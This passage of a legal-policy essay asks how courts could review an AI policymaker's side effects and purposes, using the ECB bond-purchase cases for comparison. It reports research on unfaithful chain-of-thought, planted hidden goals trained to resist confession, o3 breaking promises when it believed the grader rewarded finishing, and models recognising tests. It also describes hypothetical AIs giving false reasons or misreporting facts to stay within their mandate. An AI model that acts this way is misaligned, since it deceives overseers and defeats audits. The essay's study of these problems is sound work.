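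Most of the people in this exchange had ties to central banks. Weale and Wieladek had both worked at the Bank of England, and one of their papers had some of the largest estimates. Two of their four opponents worked for Slovakia's central bank, and a third sat on its board. The reply is right that an influential paper should not count for less because its result is large. But a court would want to know what bond purchases usually do, and on that question Weale and Wieladek have shown that the size of the gap is uncertain.

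The study also measured only the intended effects of bond buying, not the side effects. Its findings still matter under the German test, because exaggerating benefits distorts the weighing just as hiding harms does. The study does not show that central banks hide the harms, and Schnabel discusses them fairly bluntly in her speech.

Judges reviewing the ECB's policies could consult rival experts at universities, think tanks and even the Bundesbank. A court reviewing an AI policymaker's untried policy might be able to consult only another copy of the same system, which would probably make the same mistakes.

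### Impact measures for AI agents

AI researchers have tried to build the measurement of side effects into the agent itself. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An agent that gets a reward for crossing a room, and none for leaving the furniture alone, may knock over a vase to save a step. An impact measure gives each action a score for its side effects, and the designer subtracts a penalty based on that score:

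reward for the task − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and d is the distance between the two. The number β sets how much side effects count.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the distance by what the agent can no longer bring about:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over every state x in S, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

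S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in it. R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from state s, defined as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs if it takes the best route. The discount γ is at most 1, and a lower value makes distant states count as harder to reach. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching x from s. The formula takes the larger of the difference and zero so that only losses of reachability count.

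In a simple example, an agent starts at the top left of a two-by-two grid and earns 1 point for reaching the bottom right. A vase stands at the top right and breaks if the agent steps there. There are seven possible states, three with the vase whole and the agent on one of the other squares, and four with the vase broken. The agent can reach all seven from the start, but only four after breaking the vase. With γ = 1 and standing still as the baseline, stepping onto the vase incurs a penalty of 3/7, or about 0.43, and stepping down incurs none. If β is 1, the route over the vase earns a total of 0.57 points and the other route earns the full point. Without the penalty, the agent would have no reason to prefer either route.

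Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it does not have to pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = the sum, over every extra goal i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

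In these formulas s is the state before the action, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then did its best for that goal, with later rewards discounted. The task reward is r, and λ has the same role as β earlier. Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the goals.

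In the same room, suppose one extra goal pays 1 point for every step the vase is whole, and another pays 1 point for every step the agent spends in the bottom row. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the agent's possible first moves compare as follows:

| First move | Q for a whole vase | Q for the bottom row | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, onto the vase | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 0.50 |
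| Down | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Stepping down has a small penalty although it harms nothing, because it improves the agent's position for the bottom-row goal. Turner and colleagues count gains on purpose because an agent that disables its own off-switch keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a formula that counted only losses would not penalize that.

Turner and colleagues gave their agents extra goals generated at random, by assigning every state an arbitrary value, rather than telling them which objects, such as vases, to protect. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. Their explanation is that most goals depend on some of the same things, so an action that ruins one goal tends to affect others. This is encouraging for a legislature that can't list every harm in advance. But the tests took place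 in grids a few squares wide, so they are weak evidence that random goals would protect tenants or savers.

The weights are harder to defend in court. When the weight λ was above 1, the agents of Turner and colleagues never finished a task if finishing ended the episode, and when it was very small, the side effects came back. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of their weight, β, for each measure in each test and kept the one that performed best on a score hidden from the agent. That score already included the harm, so they knew the right answer before they chose the weight. A court reviewing an interest rate would not know the right answer in advance.

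*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that accepts other scoring functions in place of the Q-values. It adjusts the weight λ while the agent operates, to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Someone still has to define an undesirable outcome and notice when one happens. Such a limit would be little use to a person challenging one order, but it might be useful in a complaint about a hospital system that had made thousands of small adjustments.

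### Compared with what

Every measure of a side effect needs a baseline. Suppose an AI policymaker takes over interest rates from a committee when an index of house prices stands at 100, and a year later the index stands at 108. A court wants to know whether the system raised house prices. The figures are invented:

| Baseline | Index under the baseline | Effect of the AI policymaker |
|---|---|---|
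| The day it took over | 100 | +8 |
| What the old committee would have done | 104 | +4 |
| Leaving the interest rate unchanged | 111 | −3 |

The system's estimated effect on house prices is positive or negative depending on the row, and no amount of extra data about the 108 would show which sign is correct.

The argument over the ECB and inequality has the same structure. The campaign group Positive Money tracked the wealth of European households over time and criticised the ECB because the financial wealth of the richest fifth kept growing during its asset purchases while everyone else's stagnated. Lenza and Slacalek modelled what would have happened without the purchases and found that wealth inequality was slightly lower with them. Both could be right, since inequality can rise during a programme that slows the rise. Positive Money's graph showed inequality growing before the purchases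 began, which is a reason to doubt that they caused all of the later growth.

In the experiments with AI agents, the baseline changed what the agents did as well as how they scored. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt and a hungry person at the end of it. Agents that used the starting state as their baseline, with either of the two measures above, took the dish off the belt because nobody could restore the starting state once the person had eaten the sushi. If a rule meant to keep an AI policymaker out of housing policy required it to keep house prices where it found them, the AI would have a similar reason to obstruct a city's plan to build cheap homes.

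Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In a second grid, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With this baseline and some versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. This offsetting cancelled the benefit the agent had been built to provide.

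Both teams preferred comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues tested this baseline against the alternatives in five grids. An agent passed if it avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

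| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
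| Relative reachability, never acting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects, which would matter more in government than in a grid world. If an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt and the vase breaks three steps later, doing nothing at that later step would not have saved it, so the baseline doesn't count the damage. Both teams dealt with this by simulating what would happen if the agent stayed idle after each action. That requires a good model of the world, and a version of Turner and colleagues' agent that had no model for looking ahead failed the off-switch test.

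Doing nothing can also be the wrong comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so a self-driving system that spills the passenger's coffee looks harmless by comparison. Likewise, a central bank that leaves its interest rate alone while inflation doubles is following a drastic policy, because borrowing becomes far cheaper in real terms. The problem gets worse as people come to depend on the decision-maker. Once hospitals, buses and housing offices have arranged their work around an AI ruler's instructions, a day without instructions is a disaster, and nearly anything the system does that day looks harmless.

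A fairer baseline for a new AI policymaker is what the previous body would have done, but this gets harder to estimate over time. A court could make a reasonable guess about the old committee's next few decisions, but by the tenth year the guess would have no real basis. A better choice might be a simple written rule, such as a formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and unemployment. Krakovna and colleagues suggest something like this for the car, with following the road as the default, but warn that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. That is less of a problem here because a mandate covers one task. The rule would not have to be good policy, as long as it was fixed before the dispute so that neither side could choose the baseline that won its case.

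### Whether the evidence about an AI could be better

An AI policymaker could in principle make the same decision again, which the ECB's Governing Council cannot do. If its operators kept the exact version of the system and the data it had used, a court-appointed expert could rerun it with one input changed. For instance, the expert could remove the figures on house prices and see whether the system set the same interest rate. This would help a judge understand what the decision depended on, but it would not show how the decision affected house prices, because nobody can rerun the economy with a different interest rate.

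Simulation can fill that gap only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of their grids to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They say that exact relative reachability is intractable in anything more complex, because it compares every possible state with every other. For the euro area, a court would have to rely on the models that economists now argue about, perhaps in a larger and more detailed version. If the AI policymaker had built that version, the judges would face the problem that Fabo and colleagues described, and fewer outsiders could check the work.

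Logs are more promising. A complete record could contain the alternatives the system considered, the side effects it forecast for each, and the time of every instruction it sent. An auditor could compare thousands of old forecasts with what later happened to find out, for example, whether the system tends to underestimate harm to tenants. Auditors could also add up small adjustments that nobody would challenge individually. But a log of forecasts is evidence of what the system expected, and it may not show what the system was aiming at.

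Staged trials would improve most on the ECB's evidence about what a policy causes. The ECB runs one monetary policy for the whole euro area, so it has no untreated region to compare with. The hospital system from the earlier example could reroute buses in 20 of 40 cities, chosen by lot, and wait a year. Researchers could then compare missed appointments, late arrivals at work and fares in those cities with the other 20. If an independent office drew the lots and published beforehand which outcomes it would measure, neither the system nor its critics could pick a favourable indicator afterwards. Some people would object to getting a worse bus service by lottery, but governments often start a policy in a few places anyway, usually in ways that produce less evidence.

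A trial still misses effects that occur only when everyone takes part. Ordering landlords in one city to repair damp flats might leave rents there almost unchanged, because the city can draw on builders from elsewhere. The same order for a whole country could push up builders' wages and delay new housing. Landlords might also sell their flats in the trial cities and buy in the others, which would change the comparison group too. People who know a trial will end in a year may put off moving house or closing a business until it ends. A one-year trial of the bond purchases would have recorded only the profits, because the losses took years to appear.

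Expectations would be the hardest thing to measure. OMT worked through its announcement alone, so a study of its purchases would have found nothing. Economists who use surveys to separate surprises from expected announcements depend on the ECB being hard to predict. If an AI policymaker followed a published rule, investors would react long before each decision, leaving few surprises to study. The AI could create some by randomly varying the timing of its decisions, but this would add a little unnecessary uncertainty for everyone.

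How much a court could learn would therefore depend on the kind of policy. An AI policymaker could repeat local measures, such as changes to bus routes or clinic hours, and introduce them at different times in different places, so the evidence about their effects could be far better than anything the German judges had. If the AI set a single interest rate for a continent, judges would have a much fuller record of what it expected the rate to do, but would know little more than they do now about what the rate caused.

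## Finding out what an AI system was aiming at

A body can foresee a side effect without aiming at it. A central bank that expects its bond purchases to make government borrowing cheaper may be buying the bonds for that reason, or it may only be accepting that effect. The objective test depends on which is true, so a court that applies it has to find out why the body acted.

### How courts establish purpose for human bodies

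A public body must use its powers for the purposes they were granted for, as Parchomiuk explains in *Abuse of Discretionary Powers in Administrative Law*. In EU law, using them for anything else is called misuse of powers. The European Court of Justice, which later decided the ECB cases, stated the test in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Fedesa* (1990). A decision is a misuse only if objective, relevant and consistent evidence shows that its sole or main purpose was different from the stated one, or was to avoid a procedure that the treaty requires. Animal health companies had challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. They lost because the ban was meant to improve meat and reduce surpluses, which were both aims of agricultural policy.

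The word "main" allows for many other motives. In *France v ECSC High Authority* (1954), a case about the coal and steel market, the European Court of Justice held that an improper reason alongside proper ones does not invalidate a decision, as long as the decision does not sacrifice the main aim. Under that rule, a central bank could be pleased that buying bonds helps governments, and even count this as a reason to buy them, provided its work on inflation did not suffer.

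In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a stated purpose that looked false. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the usual rule that an agency must disclose the basis of its decision. Judges normally assess only the explanation it gave at the time, against the record it had then. Unstated reasons, including political ones, do not make a decision unlawful. Judges may inquire into what officials were thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

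The plaintiffs got that far because the government's first version of the record was incomplete. The full record added more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his job was to "find the best rationale". He sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter of request, and the Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

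The court held, by five votes to four, that the voting rights rationale "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to the agency. A different majority had found the decision reasonable on the evidence, and Roberts was the only justice in both majorities. The stated reason for a decision can therefore be adequate without being the real reason.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He expected opponents of every policy to start alleging pretext and demanding documents. *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (Murray 2020) argues that the governing statute does not forbid pretextual explanations. Even under the majority's rule, such cases will be rare, since few agencies leave such a complete trail of evidence.

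### What a model writes about its own decisions

Many current AI models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A court reviewing an AI policymaker could therefore read both its published reasons and the working that came before them. Caputo suggests that monitoring this working and studying what happens inside the model could give more assurance than human agencies offer.

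Researchers often test a model's working by planting a hint. They add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question, wait for the model to switch to B, and check whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares the working with the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in its working 93.0 percent of the time and in its answers 0.0 percent of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 percent. The census case was similar, in that the official memo left out what the internal papers contained. A court that read only the published reasons would miss nearly all of these acknowledgments, so the working has to be part of the record.

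An AI system's written reasoning can also be incomplete. Two automatic methods of scoring the same experiments gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent for how often models acknowledged hints, so expert witnesses could disagree about whether a given text discloses an influence. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints that involved social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule, so an AI policymaker's reasoning might not reveal pressure from ministers.

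In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute, and checked whether the decision changed. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem for one applicant but said good credit outweighed it for the other, and either explanation would satisfy a judge who read it alone.

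*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on fairly small models, that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even when it omits a hint the model used. This argument has some merit, because every explanation of manageable length leaves out some causes, and Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim that their models concealed anything on purpose. But in scope review, the omitted cause may be the one that the mandate rules out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that four changes to training made a model substantially more likely to mention a hint it had used, although the tests covered only arithmetic problems.

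*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives judges a reason to expect little from asking the system directly. The researchers trained two small models to predict how changes in a prompt would alter their own behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of what it does. An AI policymaker's testimony would then be a guess that an outsider could make about as well. It would also be a reason produced after the event, which courts already refuse to hear.

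Looking inside the model has not yet made up for this. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, and asked it to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but when the fact did cause the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated this only 0.6 percent of the time. Caputo's hope may still come true, but a court could not rely on such tools now.

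### Searching for a goal that someone planted

A government, a developer or an intruder might train an AI policymaker to pursue a hidden aim and deny having it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models to test how often an investigator would notice. The models each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and were then trained not to confess it.

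The investigator, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target at length and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool, which generated many fragments of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

Both the investigator and its targets were well behind the best models of 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to what an audit would achieve today. The differences between targets are more informative. With the best tool, the investigator exposed up to 86.6 percent of the models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and then received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. Whoever plants a goal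 can therefore choose training methods that make it much harder for an auditor to find.

Ten guesses would also be too many for a court, since a claimant who alleged ten secret purposes and proved one would not be very convincing. But a claimant rarely starts with nothing. The challengers in the OMT case already suspected a specific purpose, that the ECB wanted to save the euro, and testing one named suspicion is easier than searching for an unknown purpose.

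### Models that aim to please their grader

An aim can also arise without anyone planting it. Much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader scoring its answers. The model may learn to do what its developers wanted, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both approaches score equally well whenever the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

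*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The first copy should behave more honestly if the model follows its developers, and the second should if it follows the grader.

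Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from one training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
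|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on whether it thought honesty would score well. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports and, more weakly in some tests, in trivial coding style choices. On coding style, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and EU law hardly changed. These versions were not the released product, and the evidence on how the tendency grows comes from a single training run. The researchers also had to rework their documents many times before the method was reliable, so a negative result on a new model might mean only that the documents had failed.

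Pleasing a grader isn't automatically a misuse of powers. An official who signs a lawful order in the hope of promotion has not misused their powers, because courts ask what the decision was for, not what the official hoped to gain. But an AI system that aims to please its graders would pursue price stability only while it believed that they rewarded doing so. It would also give price stability as its reason, because that is the reason graders accept. It would learn to pass the EU Court's review as well if that became part of its training.

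### Running the decision again

A court's expert could test an AI policymaker's purpose by removing the benefit that lies outside its mandate, rerunning the saved system with nothing else changed, and seeing whether it still chose the same policy. Nobody could run a comparable test on Wilbur Ross by sending him back to his first week in office, taking away the Voting Rights Act, and seeing whether he still wanted a citizenship question.

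Karvonen and colleagues have automated the method for everyday behaviour. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the program's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about one or two dollars. A policy file would be far longer, but investigating it would still cost little compared with a lawsuit.

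EU law already recognises this kind of explanation in another field. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a suitable explanation could tell him how much the result would have changed if his data had been different, but handing him the algorithm would not be enough. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. An expert rerunning a policy decision would need similar access.

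Suppose an AI policymaker with a price stability mandate can buy government bonds, lend cheaply to banks, or do neither. It forecasts that both tools would have the same effect on inflation, but the bond purchases would also save the government €3 billion a year in interest. It buys bonds, gives low inflation as its reason, and is sued. The expert runs the system 100 times on the original file and 100 times on each of three edited versions. In the first, the finance ministry has already fixed its borrowing costs for years ahead, so the purchases save it nothing. In the second, inflation is already on target. The third has the same facts as the original in different words, to show how much wording alone changes the choice. The table gives the number of runs that end in bond purchases for three systems that might all have published the same explanation. The figures are invented.

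| File | Inflation-led system | Budget-led system | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Same facts, new wording | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Purchases save the government nothing | 86 | 12 | 35 |
| Inflation already on target | 3 | 84 | 4 |

The inflation-led system buys bonds whether or not the government gains, and stops when buying is no longer needed to meet the inflation target. The budget-led system keeps buying when inflation is on target and mostly stops when buying no longer saves the government money, so its stated reason is false. Over 100 runs, a rate near 90% typically varies by about 3 points by chance. The drop from 90% to 86% could easily be chance, but the drop from 90% to 12% is far too large to be.

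The mixed system acts only when inflation is too low, but it usually picks its tool based on the savings. This is probably lawful under the 1954 judgment, because the two tools do equally well on inflation and the choice doesn't compromise the system's main aim. The expert could then edit the forecasts so that lending to banks raises inflation more than buying bonds does. If the system still bought bonds, it would be giving up part of its main aim to help the budget, which would be a misuse of powers.

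### Where reruns fail

A system may notice that a file is a test. In one case reported by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 concluded that a conflict between its grader and its user was a test, and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. A budget-led system that recognised the court's file as a test could likewise behave like an inflation-led one while the expert was running it. Edits that resemble ordinary variation, such as figures from a real month in which the government borrowed very little, would reduce the risk. Højmark and colleagues avoided the problem by training new beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, but this alters the model. The operator's lawyers could fairly object that the court was examining a different system from the one that made the decisions.

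The version of the policymaker matters for the same reason. In the promise experiment, the gap between the two beliefs was 16 points early in o3's training and 78 points late in the same run. If the operators have since updated the policymaker, a rerun is evidence about the updated version. So they would have to keep the old version working, along with any tools and stored notes it used.

Models are also sensitive to things that should make no difference. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models on 3,000 short decision problems and found that the prestige of a source and the phrasing of a fact swayed decisions considerably more than names and other demographic details did. When an expert rewrites a paragraph to remove a fiscal benefit, the new wording alone may change the decision, which is why the example includes a version that changes only the wording. Some behaviour has no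 identifiable cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, and they left such cases out of their main evaluation. If an AI policymaker chose bonds in 52 of 100 runs of the original file, part of the reason it bought them is chance, and a court might reasonably treat that as a defect in itself.

Even the best expert cannot separate some facts. In the example, the finance ministry could lock in its costs while the purchases still worked. No such edit seems possible for OMT. The ECB's promise repaired the transmission of its interest rates by lowering the borrowing costs of governments in trouble, so in any file where those governments gained nothing, the promise would have failed. The EU Court could not have learned from reruns whether the ECB was trying to save its own policy or the euro, and it isn't clear that the ECB's governors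 could have told it either.

The hardest limit is that two different goals can produce the same choice in every case anyone tests. A system aiming for stable prices and a system aiming to convince its assessors that it pursues stable prices will make the same choices whenever the assessors are present, and they are always present in a court's experiment. Experts also test only for the benefits they think of. None of the four files above would show that the system chose bonds because the trades earned fees for the company that built it.

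### Compared with the ECB

The EU Court largely accepted what the ECB said about its goal, with little evidence beyond the ECB's decisions and press releases and the parties' arguments. The German Constitutional Court distrusted the ECB's account but had no way to test it either.

If an AI system had decided on the 2015 bond purchases, a rerun could have helped establish their purpose, because their benefit to public finances was at least partly separable from their effect on inflation, as in the worked example. So where a claimant names a suspected purpose and an expert can remove it from the file, purpose should be easier to establish for an AI policymaker than it was for the ECB. This holds only if the operators have kept the right version of the system, its working and the file, and if somebody independent may use them. Otherwise, a court would be worse placed than the EU Court was, because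 it would have only the system's published reasons, which the experiments give it little ground for trusting.

Courts might also be able to examine an AI system's aims with less reluctance than they show toward officials' motives. Roberts explained the rule against probing those motives partly as a way to avoid intruding on another branch of government, and Thomas feared an endless search through documents. An expert can rerun a saved file without questioning ministers or reading anyone's letters, so there is less reason to demand a strong showing of bad faith first, and judges could order reruns routinely.

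Courts would find it harder to establish an AI system's general aims than the ECB's. A model that has learned to satisfy its assessors may look the same as a loyal one in every test, and an AI system doesn't belong to a profession that judges are familiar with. There is a further problem if an AI ruler's mandate also covers public debt. The €3 billion saving would then fall within the mandate, so even if a rerun showed that the system bought bonds to help the budget, that purpose would be lawful.

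## Writing a mandate for an AI that a court could apply

A rerun might show that an AI policymaker bought bonds to help the budget, but that finding matters in court only if the mandate leaves the budget to somebody else. A legislature could make the mandate as specific as the laws under which courts rejected the CDC's eviction ban and the tariffs. It could list the permitted tools, cap their use, or reserve some areas for elected bodies. It could also set an expiry date, give each area a separate system, or require the system to refer certain decisions to a person.

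### Whether a legislature may delegate to a machine

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American limits on delegation leave room for decisions by machines. Congress must supply an intelligible principle when it delegates power, and a machine-learning algorithm needs an objective function, a formula for what it should maximise or minimise. Whoever builds the algorithm therefore has to state its goal more exactly than most statutes do. Courts are also wary of giving public power to private parties, who may use it for themselves, but Coglianese and Lehr thought this worry applied less to an algorithm, which has no interests of its own.

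They were writing about programs whose formula agency officials would choose. Today's language models get most of their tendencies from training that a government customer does not control, and the late version of o3 kept its promises mainly when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. An exact formula therefore does not guarantee that the system pursues the goal the formula was meant to capture.

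A principle as loose as "keep prices stable" would probably satisfy the limit on Congress's power to delegate, so a delegation can be lawful and still give a judge little to apply.

### Utah's closed lists

In Utah, some AI systems already work under closed lists. Their mandates are specific enough for a court to apply, although the systems treat patients rather than make policy, and the terms bind the companies that run them. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule for one company's product if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

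In autumn 2026 a system from the company Nolla Health began prescribing for acne under one of these agreements. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and no oral medicines. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale.

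Physicians review less of the AI's work as Utah's prescribing pilot progresses. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage, limited to 100 patients, in which a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. In the state's own account, two physicians approve each prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10 percent. In that account, the pilot advances only if the system agrees with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never misses a condition that should have stopped it. Because the accounts differ, a judge would need the signed agreement to know whether a missing review was a breach.

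An earlier agreement, with a company called Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew only medicines on an attached list, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The AI may not start or change a treatment, and the company may not use the agreement to offer services outside its proposal.

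To decide whether one of these systems had exceeded its mandate, a judge would mostly compare a prescription with a list, which takes no medical knowledge and no theory of the system's aims. But this check is only as reliable as the facts that decide whether the list applies. The acne system works from photographs and patients' answers, so it could keep a severe case by scoring it at 3.4. It would then prescribe a permitted cream to a patient it should have handed over, and the prescription would look lawful. The physicians' reviews would help a court because they provide a second assessment of the same face. An AI policymaker could exceed its mandate in a similar way wherever its powers depended on a fact that it established itself. If it may lend to banks only when markets are "disrupted", somebody else should decide whether markets are disrupted.

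Software can enforce part of a list by giving the system no means of sending any other order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that such controls may determine what an agent can access, but do not settle the authority under which it acts. For example, an AI with access to a health budget can make payments from it that no law allows. An auditor could look for breaches among the actions that the system was able, but not permitted, to take.

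A closed list also leaves out any tool its drafters didn't think of. If nobody listed shuttle buses, the hospital system from the earlier example could not run one, however many appointments that would save. Somebody therefore has to be able to change the list. The director of Utah's AI office can amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, and the office has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Quick removal is useful, but an official who can add tools just as quickly can widen the mandate without a vote. A legislature could let officials remove tools at once and keep the power to add them for itself.

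### Caps and what they count

A list of permitted tools limits the kind of act but not its size, as the ECB's bond purchases showed. A numerical cap, such as the ECB's limit against holding more than a third of any government's bonds, does limit size, and a judge can apply it with arithmetic.

A numerical limit can fail if it counts the wrong thing. Doctronic's pilot originally qualified for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. If 240 had been for common blood pressure pills, just ten for drugs that need closer watching would have been enough to qualify all drugs of that kind for lighter review. Utah changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. Likewise, a cap of €50 million per order would hardly restrain an AI policymaker that could issue an order every hour. An annual cap would do better, but it could still miss loan guarantees, which cost nothing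 until a borrower fails to pay.

Caps can do the most damage in a crisis. If the ECB had published a maximum for OMT, investors could have bet that the ECB would reach it, and the promise might well have failed. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker wants legislators to decide in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limit of its powers in an emergency. Legislators could let an AI policymaker exceed a cap for, say, ten days, after which the extra power would lapse unless they voted to extend it. Ten days would be enough for some emergencies, but it would not have given investors the open-ended promise that made OMT work.

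### Areas kept for elected bodies

Tucker's book also sets out criteria for giving a task to an unelected body insulated from politics. The legislature should be able to state the goal, and society's preferences about it should be fairly stable. The policy should be one that politicians would find it hard to stick to without such a body. Experts, including some outside the body, should expect its tools to work. The body should not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Tucker also asks whether the legislature can oversee the work.

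A program that set one interest rate would meet most of these criteria about as well as a central bank does. An AI ruler would fail several, including the one that bars big choices about values. It could also fail the criterion about tools if it kept inventing methods that no outside expert had seen work.

Van 't Klooster argues that central banks' mandates leave major value choices open, which casts doubt on whether the banks themselves meet Tucker's criteria. The requirement of "adequate collateral" does not settle whether the ECB should treat a coal company's bonds like a wind farm's, though the decision affects what each pays to borrow. The ECB must also support the Union's general economic policies, but the treaty does not rank them. Under Tucker's criteria, the remedy is to narrow the bank's task so that politicians make these choices. If van 't Klooster is right, new value choices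 will arise whenever the bank adopts a new tool, so the legislature will have to keep narrowing the task.

Drafters can at least name the choices they foresee. Caputo suggests ruling out delegation in some areas, or requiring heavy human involvement, and gives the military use of autonomous AI as an example. The hospital system's mandate could reserve decisions about housing standards, rents, the allocation of public flats and bus fares for humans. If a court classified the damp order as housing policy, it would then have a rule forbidding the order.

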